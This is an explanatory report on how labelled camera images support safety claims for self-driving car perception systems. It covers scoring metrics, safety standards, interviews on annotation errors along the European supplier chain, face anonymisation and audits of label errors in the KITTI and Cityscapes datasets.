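# Data quality and safety assurance for camera-based perception in self-driving vehicles

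## How labelled images become evidence of safety

Driver-assistance and self-driving systems that rely on cameras need software, called the perception system, to turn images of the road into a description the rest of the car can act on. The description might include where pedestrians and lane lines are and whether the next forty metres of road are clear. Some cars give the perception system only camera images, while others add data from radar or lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The main component of the perception system is a neural network, which learns what pedestrians look like from a very large number of images in which people have marked them, rather than from rules written by engineers. Engineers then test the network on other images marked in the same way. The marked images shape the product and also supply much of the evidence that it is safe to put on the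 road.

### What comes out of a perception system

For every camera frame, an object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a size, a class such as "pedestrian" or "truck", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Other parts of the network trace lane lines, read traffic lights and signs, and mark free space, the drivable surface that nothing occupies. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm, 2025) lists the same outputs as the ones most driving datasets have to support.

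Planning software uses the list of detected objects to decide whether to brake or steer. If a pedestrian is missing from the list, the planner has no reason to brake for them. If the list includes a pedestrian who is not there, the car may brake hard in front of following traffic. Some newer cars instead use an end-to-end model, a single network that turns sensor input into a driving path without a separately checked list of objects.

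### From recording to release and back

Engineers first specify what the dataset must contain, such as which countries, what share of night and rain images, and how many distinct traffic lights at minimum. Cars then record footage, most of which shows ordinary road, so engineers select for labelling the frames that help meet an unmet requirement or are of a kind the current model handles badly. Annotators draw boxes around objects and assign each a class. They follow an annotation guideline, which sets out what to label and how, including whether a person pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian or a cyclist. Engineers call the resulting labels ground truth because they treat them as correct when training and scoring the network, although the labels may contain errors.

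Much labelling now begins with auto-labelling, in which a larger model proposes the labels and people check them. This model does not have to run in real time, and it can use sensors or later frames that the car does not have. Abbaspour and colleagues say that one widely used tool saves up to about a third of the manual effort, but that these models make unpredictable errors, which keeps human review slow.

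Engineers then split the labelled images into three sets. The network learns only from the training set, which is the largest. Engineers use the validation set to adjust settings and choose among candidate models. They keep the test set back until the end and report the score on it. If test images resemble training images too closely, the score comes out too high, a fault called data leakage.

After release, cars on the road produce new data. Engineers flag wrong detections and labelling errors, send those frames back to the annotators, retrain the network on the corrected data and release it again. The industry calls this loop the data flywheel. It improves the product, but *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) points out that further training changes the network's weights and makes earlier validation obsolete. The network therefore needs fresh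 testing after each retraining, and a test set that engineers consult every time gradually becomes another validation set.

### How engineers score a detector

A detector's box rarely matches the annotator's box exactly, so engineers need a rule for when the two agree. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area the boxes share by the area they cover together. If two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels are offset sideways by 2 pixels, they share 8 × 10 = 80 pixels and together cover 100 + 100 − 80 = 120, so the IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. This detection passes under a common rule that requires an IoU of at least 0.5. If the box is also shifted 2 pixels down, the shared area falls to 64, the combined area rises to 136, and the detection fails with an IoU of 0.47. For boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, the same diagonal shift gives an IoU of 0.92. Small errors in placing a box, by the detector or the annotator,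 therefore lower the IoU most for objects that appear small in the image, which in road scenes are usually far away.

Suppose a test set contains 100 pedestrians. The detector finds 90 of them and also reports 10 that are not there. Precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is 90/100, or 0.9. The miss rate, the share of real pedestrians it fails to find, is 10%. Engineers discard boxes whose confidence score is below a threshold, and changing that threshold typically improves one measure and worsens the other. With a lower threshold, the same detector might find 95 pedestrians and raise 40 false alarms, for a miss rate of 5% and a precision of 95/135, or 0.70.

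Mean average precision (mAP) condenses the whole range of cut-offs into one number from 0 to 1. The calculation ranks all the boxes of one class by confidence and takes the precision at each correct box. If there are four pedestrians and the ranked boxes are right, right, wrong, right, wrong, precision at the three correct boxes is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and the pedestrian the detector never found counts as zero. The average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4 = 0.69. The mAP is the mean of the average precisions for every class. If cars reach 0.89, the mAP over the two classes is 0.79, which hides how much worse the detector does on people. Benchmarks differ in details such as the IoU they require, so two mAP figures are comparable only under the same rules.

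All these scores are estimates. If a detector misses 10 of 100 pedestrians, the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate is about 5% to 18%, and that range applies only to pedestrians like those in the test set.

### Driving conditions, faults and shortcomings

Manufacturers claim that a system is safe within its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, light and speeds it is designed for. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, also includes limits on geography and time of day. Under guidance from the University of York, a vehicle must detect when it is no longer within its ODD, and then either hand control to a human driver or reach a state of minimal risk. A manufacturer that cannot show that the system is safe enough within its ODD may have to narrow the ODD.

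Teams that build datasets also use the ODD to decide what data to collect. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 practitioners at five companies, recruited largely through the Swedish car industry. Teams sort camera data by the descriptions in the ODD, find conditions with too little data, such as night or snow, and collect more. Some data, such as images of animals on the road, is hard to collect. In other cases, it is hard to define what sufficient coverage would be. One interviewee asked whether covering child pedestrians would mean having enough bounding-box sizes, enough kinds of surroundings, or enough variety among the children.

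Two standards cover different ways a system can cause harm inside its ODD. ISO 26262 is the standard for functional safety, which is protection against harm from faults in electronics and software. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) covers random hardware failures, such as a memory chip that goes bad, and systematic failures, such as a design mistake. Engineers assign each hazard an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, which determines how strict their countermeasures must be. A working draft of the next edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7*, expressly excludes nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing has broken.

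ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies in the specification or performance of the system. If a camera cable corrodes and the picture disappears, that is a functional safety problem. If the camera, cable and computer all work but the detector fails to report a person standing against a low sun, that is a SOTIF problem. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) gives a detector's misclassifications as the typical SOTIF hazard, and describes how the standard sorts situations into four groups: known safe, known unsafe, unknown unsafe and unknown safe. The unknown unsafe situations are the hardest to cover with images, because a test set can only contain situations that somebody thought to collect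 or happened to record.

### Why a learned detector strains the older standards

ISO 26262 follows the V model. Engineers break a safety goal into increasingly detailed requirements down one arm of the V, then verify each piece of the product against its requirement up the other. This works when the requirements are complete. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, doubted that anyone could write a complete specification for recognising a pedestrian, since people themselves seem to grasp such categories partly through examples. In a learned detector, the training set takes the place of the missing specification, but *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) states, "A training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification." Unlike a specification, which covers every possible input, a training set is a finite sample that may contain too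 few of the rare and dangerous cases.

Salay and colleagues identified several steps that engineers can take towards assurance. Engineers can trace the requirement "identify pedestrians" to a hazard, write detailed requirements for the data and check the data against them. They can also use partial rules, such as that no pedestrian is taller than nine feet, to filter out false alarms. For the highest integrity levels, the researchers did not expect more or better data to bring the error rate low enough. They recommended redundancy, such as separate pedestrian recognisers trained on different data, whose disagreement would reveal a failure.

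*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) extends the objection to ISO 21448, arguing that both standards presuppose exhaustive requirements. The criticism seems fairer to ISO 26262 than to ISO 21448, which includes insufficient specification among the hazard sources it is meant to address. Ullrich and colleagues give a more precise account of the difficulty, in which assumptions about how the system works are contained in its architecture and training data, and assumptions about where it may operate are contained in its test data. Verifying those assumptions therefore requires examining the data. ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on AI in road vehicles, sets out how to do that for datasets.

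### Good data for what?

Engineers commonly define data quality as "fitness for use", a phrase that *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) traces to the 1950s. The standard ISO 5259, as reproduced in *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026), similarly defines it as meeting the organisation's own requirements for a specific context. A dataset's quality therefore depends on what it is used for. *A Novel Multi-layer Task-centric and Data Quality Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of buildings in the background, which are mostly redundant for motorway driving but necessary for parking or working out the car's position.

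Researchers have split data quality into dimensions since the 1990s, and three of them recur in work on driving data. Completeness means that everything the task needs is present; a dataset without night images is incomplete for a car that drives at night. Accuracy means that the label matches the scene, with the right class and the box in the right place. Consistency means that different annotators, projects and sensors agree. One of Habibullah and colleagues' interviewees described annotators who became thoroughly confused when they had to mark whether another vehicle was "in our lane" while their own car was changing lanes. The 18 kinds of annotation error in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) fall under the same three dimensions.

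Fitness for use has a weakness as a safety concept, because a company that sets low requirements for its data can easily meet them. Dataset requirements are checkable statements of what the data must contain and how accurate it must be. They need to follow from what the vehicle has to do safely.

### The chain of claims

Makers set out that reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety cases are also gaining a legal role. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, which centre on a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that makers must show that the system poses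 no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human.

A manufacturer might claim that its car stops for pedestrians on city streets by day and night, and offer a detector's test score on labelled images as evidence. The score supports that claim only if five other claims are true.

1. The labels are right. If annotators overlooked people in dark clothing, the network may learn to overlook them, and the test will not show it, because the test labels have the same gap.
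2. The data covers the ODD. Night streets have to be there in sufficient number, and so do children, wheelchair users and people half hidden behind parked cars. The usual word for this is representativeness.
3. The test set is independent of the training set. Without that, the score partly measures memory.
4. The score supports the claim about the vehicle. A miss rate is a statement about images, and the maker's assertion is about a moving car.
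5. The claim stays true after release, when streets, vehicles, weather and the software itself change.

A detector's score on labelled images needs further argument before it can support a claim about the vehicle's safety. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, illustrate this with two sample claims from an earlier safety-case template. One is that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles. The other is that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template doesn't show how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate. An overall score also treats all misses alike, although missing a nearby vehicle may be dangerous and missing a distant one harmless.

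Engineers can link test scores to safety by starting from a hazard. For a car waiting to turn left across traffic, they work out which sequences of missed or misplaced oncoming vehicles would make it pull out. They then set upper limits on how often the situation arises, how often such a sequence occurs in it, and how often a crash follows. In an invented example, if the limits are one situation every 10 kilometres, one such sequence per million situations, and a crash in half of those cases, this hazard causes at most one crash per 20 million kilometres. The method identifies test scores that are relevant to risk, such as the frequency of misses within 20 metres of the car. It assumes that the rest of the system works as designed and that the engineers have listed every dangerous pattern of misses. Test scores cannot establish the second assumption.

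After release, nobody labels the camera images as the car drives, so nobody can compute a miss rate in real time. Abbaspour and colleagues instead describe software that monitors for changes in the network's confidence or for inputs that differ from the training data, backed up by samples that people label later. The early signals are only indirect, since a network can be confident and wrong. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft UN rules would require manufacturers to investigate and report safety-relevant occurrences and use what they learn to refine their list of hazards.

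Practitioners find it hard to work back from what a vehicle must do to the labels it needs. Habibullah and colleagues' interviewees could often link what a function must do to the accuracy it needs from the perception system, but found it harder to turn that accuracy into requirements for data and annotation. One could estimate how accurate the system had to be, but could not work out from that how precise to make the annotations.

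## Interviews along the European annotation supply chain

The people who know how accurate a perception system must be and the people who draw the bounding boxes on its images usually work for different companies. A vehicle maker, or original equipment manufacturer (OEM), buys much of its driving software from direct suppliers, called Tier 1 suppliers. A Tier 1 supplier may in turn buy its labels from a Tier 2 company, such as an annotation firm. Each company tells the next what it needs through contracts, specifications and annotation guidelines. Researchers based mainly in Gothenburg, Sweden, have interviewed people at every level of this chain about how companies pass on these instructions and how labeling errors arise.

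### Buying labels without a measure of quality

*Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) draws on the same 19 interviewees as Habibullah and colleagues. They came from three OEMs, one supplier and one annotation company, and the seven group interviews took place between December 2021 and April 2022. The researchers then presented their findings at a workshop where 25 practitioners, including five of the interviewees, voted on which problems mattered most.

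Teams found it hard to specify data in advance because they learn which data they need by training models on the data they already have. One interviewee described a loop of recording footage, annotating it, training a model, counting the examples of each class and then searching for more of the scarce ones. Some teams specify in writing how many images they want and in what proportions, but they have no agreed measure of variety, so a team could order 10,000 images of pedestrians and receive 10,000 images of similar adults on similar pavements. Data needs also change during development because engineers narrow the ODD when they find conditions that the function cannot handle.

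Labels are also hard to specify. The interviewees agreed that cost grows in proportion to the number of images but exponentially with the quality of annotation, so a team with a fixed budget has to choose between more images and better annotation. Yet they had no settled definition of annotation quality, which could mean how tightly a box fits, whether the class is right, or how many objects in a frame have labels. Even after setting a quality requirement, one interviewee did not know how to check that annotators had met it.

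Two interviewees from one session cared more about consistency than about how well boxes fit. In their experience, errors of a few pixels were easy to see and easier to fix. The bigger problem was that hundreds of annotators had read the specification differently, so the same type of object got different classes in different images. The workshop votes also favoured consistency over precision. Of 31 votes on annotation problems, about five went to consistency, one to precision and none to pixel precision. Heyn and colleagues recommend concentrating on consistency, based on experience and a handful of votes rather than a measured effect on a model. Their advice probably holds better for near objects than for distant ones, which have smaller boxes. Shifting a box of 10 by 10 pixels two pixels across and two down is enough to fail the common IoU test.

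Contracts leave much of this open. One interviewee at a supplier said that customers usually give very abstract requirements, such as to "never miss a single pedestrian, ever", which the supplier has to break down into feasible ones. Neither side can easily define success for a model that will always make some errors, and without that definition they cannot work out how precise the annotation must be. OEMs press their suppliers for better quality metrics, which the suppliers struggle to develop.

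The usual way of buying car parts works poorly for data. A purchasing manager sends a drawing to five vendors and picks the cheapest, but data requirements change too often to be fixed in a drawing. One interviewee's company therefore chose suppliers that let it change requirements without renegotiating the commercial terms. Suppliers also normally treat their development work as intellectual property and show it only at on-site reviews, but the buyer may later have to prove in court which data went into the system.

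The instructions to annotators also have gaps. One interviewee did not know whether an annotator who could not identify an object should guess its class or mark it as unclear. Some annotators also have a time limit, which might be 20 seconds per image.

### How the researchers arrived at 18 kinds of error

For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Hina Saeeda of Chalmers University of Technology and three co-researchers held 19 interviews with 20 experts between October 2024 and April 2025. The experts worked at one OEM, three Tier 1 suppliers, two Tier 2 companies, and four universities and research institutes. Each interview lasted at least two hours, and the transcripts cover more than 50 hours.

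The researchers divided the transcripts into about 1,050 passages of roughly three sentences and tagged each by topic. Two of them did this independently and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.8. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If both people used two tags equally often, they would agree on 50% of passages by chance, and a kappa of 0.8 would mean that they agreed on 90%, since (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. The researchers equate their kappa with 80% agreement, which somewhat understates how often they agreed.

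The tagging produced 64 candidate problems. The researchers dropped those with three mentions or fewer, merged others that overlapped, and sorted the remaining 18 under the three dimensions of data quality.

| Group | Error type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Attribute omission | Labels lack details, such as whether an object is half hidden |
| | Missing feedback loop | Nobody reports recurring mistakes, so they continue |
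| | Privacy and compliance omission | Faces stay visible, or teams drop sensitive images |
| | Edge-case omission | The guideline has no rule for a rare scene |
| | Selection bias | Common conditions crowd out the others |
| | Synchronisation issues | Sensors record the same object at different times or places |
| Accuracy | Wrong class label | A van becomes a truck |
| | Bounding-box errors | The box is too large, too small or out of place |
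| | Granularity mismatch | Labels are too coarse or too detailed for the task |
| | Insufficient guidance | The guideline does not explain how to label, for example in poor visibility |
| | Bias-driven errors | Annotators repeat a habit or accept a tool's suggestion |
| Consistency | Inter-annotator disagreement | Two people label the same object differently |
| | Ambiguous instructions | The rules allow several readings |
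| | Lack of purpose knowledge | Annotators do not know what the labels are for |
| | Misaligned hand-offs | Instructions change or disappear between teams |
| | Limited review and logging | Few people check labels or record decisions |
| | Lack of frameworks and standards | Every company follows its own rules |
| | Cross-modality misalignment | Camera, radar and lidar labels do not line up |

Some types overlap. Insufficient guidance and ambiguous instructions can describe the same flawed guideline page, and the two types about sensors are similar. A lidar scans different objects at different moments, and poor handling of this timing has left some boxes in driving datasets up to 2.5 metres out of place, according to *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026).

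Interviews can reveal which kinds of error occur and how practitioners explain them, but not how many labels are wrong. The researchers counted mentions of problems; measured error rates come from audits of public datasets. The researchers' cut-off also favours problems that many people talk about. It excluded less frequently mentioned problems such as skipped frames and labelling models that overlook unusual objects, either of which could matter more to safety than some of the 18 problems on the list.

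One of the four researchers, Tommy Johansson, works for Kognic, a Swedish annotation company. The finding that vague instructions cause many errors suits firms that receive instructions from clients, but it also had some support from the buying side. A machine-learning expert at the OEM said that teams who annotate in-house may pass on details in meetings instead of writing them down, and then forget them. The researchers presented *Data Annotation Errors in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2026) at a conference on AI engineering in Rio de Janeiro.

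### Missing weather and missing feedback

The completeness problems that interviewees mentioned most were selection bias and missing feedback loops. One interviewee said that most datasets show sunny conditions and that models then struggle in rain or at night. Training reduces a network's total error over all the training images, so rare conditions have little influence on the result. A test set from the same footage hides the weakness. Suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians in dry weather and 30% in rain, and only 2% of the pedestrians in the test set are in the rain. The overall miss rate is 5.5%, barely above the dry-weather rate.

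Missing attributes make such a weakness hard to find. If the labels do not record the weather, or which people are half hidden, engineers cannot calculate separate miss rates for those cases without going back through the images.

An annotator may see that a labeling rule does not fit the images but have no way to tell the engineers who wrote it, so the same mistake recurs in batch after batch. A quality expert at an annotation firm called this missing feedback loop the most striking gap in the process. The repetition matters because a network can partly average out random errors but learns to reproduce repeated ones.

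### Trams, tight boxes and rubber-stamped labels

The head of research at a Tier 1 supplier recalled a project whose list of classes came from the United States and did not include trams. With such a list, annotators must label a tram as something else or leave it unlabelled. Training treats unlabelled trams as background, so the network learns not to report them. The test will not catch this, because the test labels have no trams either. If some annotators label trams as buses, the planner may predict that a tram will steer around an obstacle.

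A validation expert at the OEM warned against "optimistic" boxes that are smaller than the object, because the car would then overestimate the space around it. Some clients set a tolerance of 10 pixels for box errors, which is strict for a truck that fills half the image but is half the width of a pedestrian who appears 20 pixels wide.

Some bias-driven errors arise with auto-labelling. A researcher told the interviewers that annotators over-trusted the tools and accepted their suggestions without proper checking. A wrong box is easier to notice than a missing one. If the labelling model overlooks a person in dark clothing, annotators have no box to correct, and the finished labels show no one there. A model trained on these labels may learn to miss such people too, and then propose labels for the next batch.

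*The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025) reports that participants changed little when they checked boxes that a model had drawn on images of Indian traffic. About 1.6% of the annotations were adjustments to a box, 1.3% were new boxes and 6.7% were deletions, so the final positions stayed very close to the model's. The model may have been good, or the participants may have looked only briefly. To find out which, experts would have to label a sample without seeing the model's boxes.

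### Guidelines that people read differently

One interviewee at an annotation firm thought annotators should not have to read 140 pages to understand a guideline. Guidelines grow because each confusing image seems to need another rule. But an annotator with 20 seconds per image has to rely on memory instead of looking up rules, and different people remember different rules. A longer guideline can therefore make labels less consistent.

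A single undefined word in a guideline can make labels inconsistent. In one project, annotators had to label "relevant" pedestrians, but the guideline did not define the term. One annotator might label everyone in view, and another only people near the kerb. The network is then trained on similar people who sometimes have a box and sometimes don't, which is likely to lower its confidence when it detects them. Some detections will fall below the threshold at which the car acts. Test scores also become hard to interpret, because correctly detecting an unlabelled pedestrian counts as a false alarm.

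Annotators could settle some of these cases themselves if they knew the purpose of the labels. A machine-learning expert at a Tier 1 supplier reported that annotators often say they could do better if they knew what the data was meant to train. An annotator who knows the data is for emergency braking has a reason to label a person stepping out between parked cars.

Companies commonly check consistency by giving several people the same image and measuring their agreement, but high agreement does not prove that the labels are right. For *BMD-45* (2026), a set of images from roadside traffic cameras, three to nine people labelled each image, starting from boxes that a model had drawn. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for larger groups, was high at about 0.86. Yet their consensus had a false-negative rate of 15.7% against experts' labels, meaning that it lacked objects the experts had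 labelled. The kappa covered only the class that people gave to each box, so an object that everyone overlooked could not lower it.

### One requirement from carmaker to annotator

A participant in Habibullah and colleagues' interviews gave a typical starting point, that a car should not collide with an object more than once in a billion hours. Annotators need more specific instructions, such as whether to draw a box around a person reflected in a shop window. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (Peng, Saeeda and colleagues, 2025) gives a constructed example of how an OEM, a Tier 1 supplier and an annotation firm might turn such a target into annotation instructions.

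The OEM wants an emergency brake for city streets and counts any missed person within 50 metres as a safety failure. The Tier 1 needs to separate pedestrians from riders, because someone on an e-scooter moves faster and the car has to brake earlier. The annotation firm receives images full of reflections and partly hidden people. If it is told only to "label pedestrians and riders", several things can go wrong.

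- Someone pushing an e-scooter becomes a rider, because the annotator sees the scooter. The car then expects a walking person to move at scooter speed.
- One annotator boxes only the visible torso of a person behind a parked car, while another estimates the whole body. The software needs the position of the feet to work out where the person is standing. On a flat road, a box that ends at the waist makes the person seem farther away.
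- The 50-metre limit disappears. An annotator with only a camera image cannot tell whether a small figure is 45 or 60 metres away.

In each case the annotator is given a rule without the reason for it. Participants in the study of annotation errors described similar losses of information in practice. One said that an OEM's requirements may not go directly to suppliers, and that the instructions are incomplete or altered by the time they reach annotators.

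Peng and colleagues propose two documents to prevent this. The companies use the first, a negotiation card, to agree on the purpose of the labels, the class definitions, the checks and who may change the rules. In the example, a person pushing a scooter is a pedestrian, and a wheelchair user is a rider with an extra "wheelchair" label because of the lower speed. The companies also agree on quotas, such as at least 10% wheelchair users and 5% children among the people in the dataset. The second document, a specification, gives the situation, action, reason and test for each rule. For a half-hidden pedestrian, annotators draw the full estimated body, including the feet, because the software uses it to predict the person's path.

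Such an agreement is also hard to check. In the example, the labels must miss fewer than 1% of road users, and reviewers check 10% of a weekly delivery of 1,000 frames. Suppose those 100 frames contain 500 road users and the reviewers find three that the labels missed. The miss rate is 0.6% and the batch passes, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 1.7%, so the true rate could be above the limit.

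The researchers checked their documents against 44 root causes of the 18 error types. They judged that the card addresses 29 of the causes and the specification addresses 18. They had not yet tried either document in an industrial project, and they acknowledge that neither would prevent fatigue or too much trust in tools.

### What practitioners recommend

*RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) uses interviews with the same 20 people to examine annotation requirements, the standards and instructions that govern the work. "RE" stands for requirements engineering. The paper dates the interviews from September 2024 to February 2025, slightly earlier than the study of errors does. Because the interviewees are the same, the two papers should count as one body of evidence.

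Gaps in the rules for rare cases came up in 16 of the 19 interviews, and ambiguous requirements in 15. Interviewees also described requirements that changed during a project or contradicted one another, and shortages of time, money and skilled people. One reported that a team had cut manual checks from 10% to 5% of labels. Another estimated that repairing errors caused by a tight budget cost three times as much as labelling properly at the start. These are individual recollections, but they suggest why choosing the cheapest annotation firm may not save money.

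The interviewees recommended involving lawyers and safety engineers before labelling starts, so that the rules do not have to change later. They advised trying a draft guideline on a few annotators and rewriting the parts that confuse them. One interviewee pointed out that a guideline cannot be very concise and also cover every detail. The interviewees also wanted examples and explanations inside the annotation tool, regular sessions in which annotators compare their decisions, and bonuses for accuracy rather than speed.

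Several recommendations concern version tracking. When a client wants a new property in the labels, an annotation firm may have to send finished batches back for correction. If nobody records which batch follows which version of the rules, old and new labels mix in the training set. One interviewee's team could not find out which version had caused a problem.

Saeeda and Abraham (2026) describe a broader form of this problem in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*. They interviewed 16 people from 13 companies and three research institutes between March and June 2025. They define requirements debt as incomplete, ambiguous or outdated requirements that cause more work later. For example, a team may extend its system from detecting pedestrians to predicting where they will walk. The system then needs consistent positions from one frame to the next, but the written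 requirements may still cover only single images, so the annotators keep working as before.

To check the list of 18 errors, the researchers gave a questionnaire to four practitioners: a safety expert at an OEM, a machine-learning engineer at a Tier 1 supplier, and a customer-services director and a perception expert at Tier 2 companies. The safety expert likened the list to the failure-mode catalogues that car engineers use in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, engineers list the ways a part can fail, with the causes and consequences, and score each failure so that they can deal with the worst first. The list of annotation errors has no such scores, so a Tier 2 expert asked for a matrix of severity and probability, which the researchers plan to add.

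The other practitioners saw the list as a checklist for new projects and as training material. Their answers show that people in the industry recognise the errors and like having names for them. It is still unknown whether teams that use the list or follow the recommendations produce better labels.

### Blurred faces and excluded scenes

Camera cars film people without their consent. In *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023) write that privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) leave a choice between obtaining consent, which is often impractical, and anonymising the data. Developers of driving datasets usually blur faces and licence plates. One interviewee in the study of annotation errors found parts of the GDPR unclear and saw a risk of misinterpreting them.

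The study lists privacy under completeness because teams sometimes drop sensitive images altogether, which may be more cautious than necessary. In Peng and colleagues' example, annotators flag scenes such as accidents for review and exclude them from the dataset. This protects the people involved but also removes some of the few images of dangerous situations.

Blurring tools miss some faces and plates, and they also blur parts of the image that contain neither. In *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation*, Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026) tested several tools on 300 of their own street images, counting a face or plate as protected if the blur covered at least 80% of its box. EgoBlur, at its default setting, protected 43% of faces and 41% of plates, while UrbanAnonymizer protected 94% and 73%. Their own method, which they had tuned on recordings from the same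 cameras, protected 97% and 93%, and it did about as well on a separate public set of 3,203 images. On the public set, UrbanAnonymizer also blurred about 14 regions per image that contained no face, so a tool that misses few faces can still damage much of the street scene.

To measure how blurring affects training, Hukkelås and Lindseth anonymised the people in public datasets, trained networks on the altered images and tested them on the originals. This is the right comparison because a car's cameras record people without blur. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, average precision for people was 0.350 with the original images and 0.349 with blurred faces. On another driving dataset, BDD100K, it fell from 0.320 to 0.317. Blurring whole bodies cut the two scores to 0.021 and 0.005. Replacing people with computer-generated bodies recovered only part of the loss.

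Blurring faces had little effect partly because there were few faces to blur. The researchers' face detector found a face on about a quarter of the people in Cityscapes and on 7% of those in BDD100K, since most people in street scenes are small or look away from the camera. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people often face the camera, blurring faces cut the average precision for locating points on the body from 0.652 to 0.535. With synthetic faces, it fell only to 0.606. The researchers suspect that the network learns to treat the blur as a sign of a person, though people on real streets aren't blurred.

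*Zenseact Open Dataset* (2023) reports a similar test of two detectors on driving images. Neither lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy after training on images with blurred or synthetic faces. These results support blurring faces for ordinary detection of people and vehicles. They are weaker evidence for pedestrians close to the car, because an average over all distances can hide a loss of accuracy on them. These pedestrians' faces are the largest in the image, and they are the most dangerous to miss.

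Blurring does more harm when software has to judge which way a person is facing, for example to predict whether a pedestrian has seen the car. Buettner and colleagues ran a body-pose detector on original and anonymised versions of their images and scored how well the two sets of results matched. The score was 0.541 with blurred heads and 0.796 with synthetic heads that kept the original head position. The reference was the detector's own output on the original images rather than human labels, so the scores reflect the information lost through anonymisation, not the detector's accuracy. In Peng and colleagues' example, blurring takes place before annotation, so annotators would have to label the direction of a pedestrian's gaze without seeing the face.

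## Label errors found in public driving datasets

Interviews along the supply chain produced a list of 18 kinds of annotation error but no error rates. Measuring them requires rechecking the labels, and carmakers seldom open their data for that, so researchers audit public datasets instead. Universities and companies have released these datasets so that anyone can train a detector and compare scores. Researchers have most often audited KITTI, a set of street images that a research team recorded around Karlsruhe, Germany, and published in 2012. Carmakers train on much larger private collections, so KITTI's error rates do not apply directly to cars on sale.

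### Labelling KITTI again

The most thorough way to find label errors is to have many people label the same images independently and compare the results with the original labels. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues did this in *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) for the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images, which originally had 896 pedestrian labels.

1. Three annotators drew a box around every person not yet marked. In a separate round, three annotators put a point on each person and then drew boxes around the points. Merging both rounds caught people whom one of them had overlooked.
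2. For each box, 11 people answered whether it showed a real human being, and 11 answered what the person was doing, because KITTI's pedestrian class covers people who stand or walk. Where they disagreed, the researchers asked 11 more.
3. The researchers multiplied the two shares. If 10 of 11 people saw a real human and 9 of 11 saw someone standing or walking, the box got a probability of 0.91 × 0.82 = 0.74. By default they accepted boxes that reached 0.5.
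4. They compared the accepted boxes with the original labels. A pedestrian whose box touched no original box had been overlooked, and one whose best match had an IoU below 0.5 had a misplaced label.

Each box took about 48 answers and two minutes of answering time, in addition to the time spent drawing it. In a sample of 200 images, the new labels seemed to miss only about 0.5% of pedestrians.

KITTI's original labels omitted 228 pedestrians and misplaced the boxes of 156 more. That count leaves out people less than 25 pixels tall and people in "don't care" areas, where KITTI's makers deliberately left objects unlabelled. With other choices about size, agreement and these areas, the number of overlooked pedestrians ranges from 42 to 683. The 42 were all at least 40 pixels tall, and nearly everyone recognised them. The researchers report that the labels miss 18% to 49% of pedestrians, but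 they count misplaced boxes as misses, so this range overstates how many pedestrians were left unlabelled. Three of the six researchers list Quality Match, a company in Heidelberg, as their affiliation.

The group then extended the audit in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026). They relabelled all 7,481 KITTI training images for seven classes, which raised the number of labelled objects from 39,597 to 63,348, and also relabelled images from Cityscapes. Three experts then searched a sample of images from each dataset for objects that were still unlabelled. KITTI's original labels omitted 41.5% of the visible objects, and the new ones omitted 11.6%. For Cityscapes, the figures were 11.1% and 3.8%.

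The error rate depends heavily on which objects are counted. Here are the errors as a percentage of the original labels, first for all objects and then only for objects that are at least 40 pixels tall and whose class at least 80% of the annotators agreed on.

| Dataset and objects | Omitted | Misplaced | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, all | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| KITTI, large and clear | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
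| Cityscapes, all | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Cityscapes, large and clear | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

Most of the objects missing from KITTI's labels are therefore small, distant or hard to make out. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) found a similar pattern in a smaller check of 97 KITTI images. Correcting the labels raised the number of boxes from 566 to 955, and 425 of the 430 added objects were cars, mostly far away, half hidden or cut off by the edge of the image. Whether such cars should be labelled depends on the dataset requirements, but the misplaced boxes on large objects are errors under almost any requirements.

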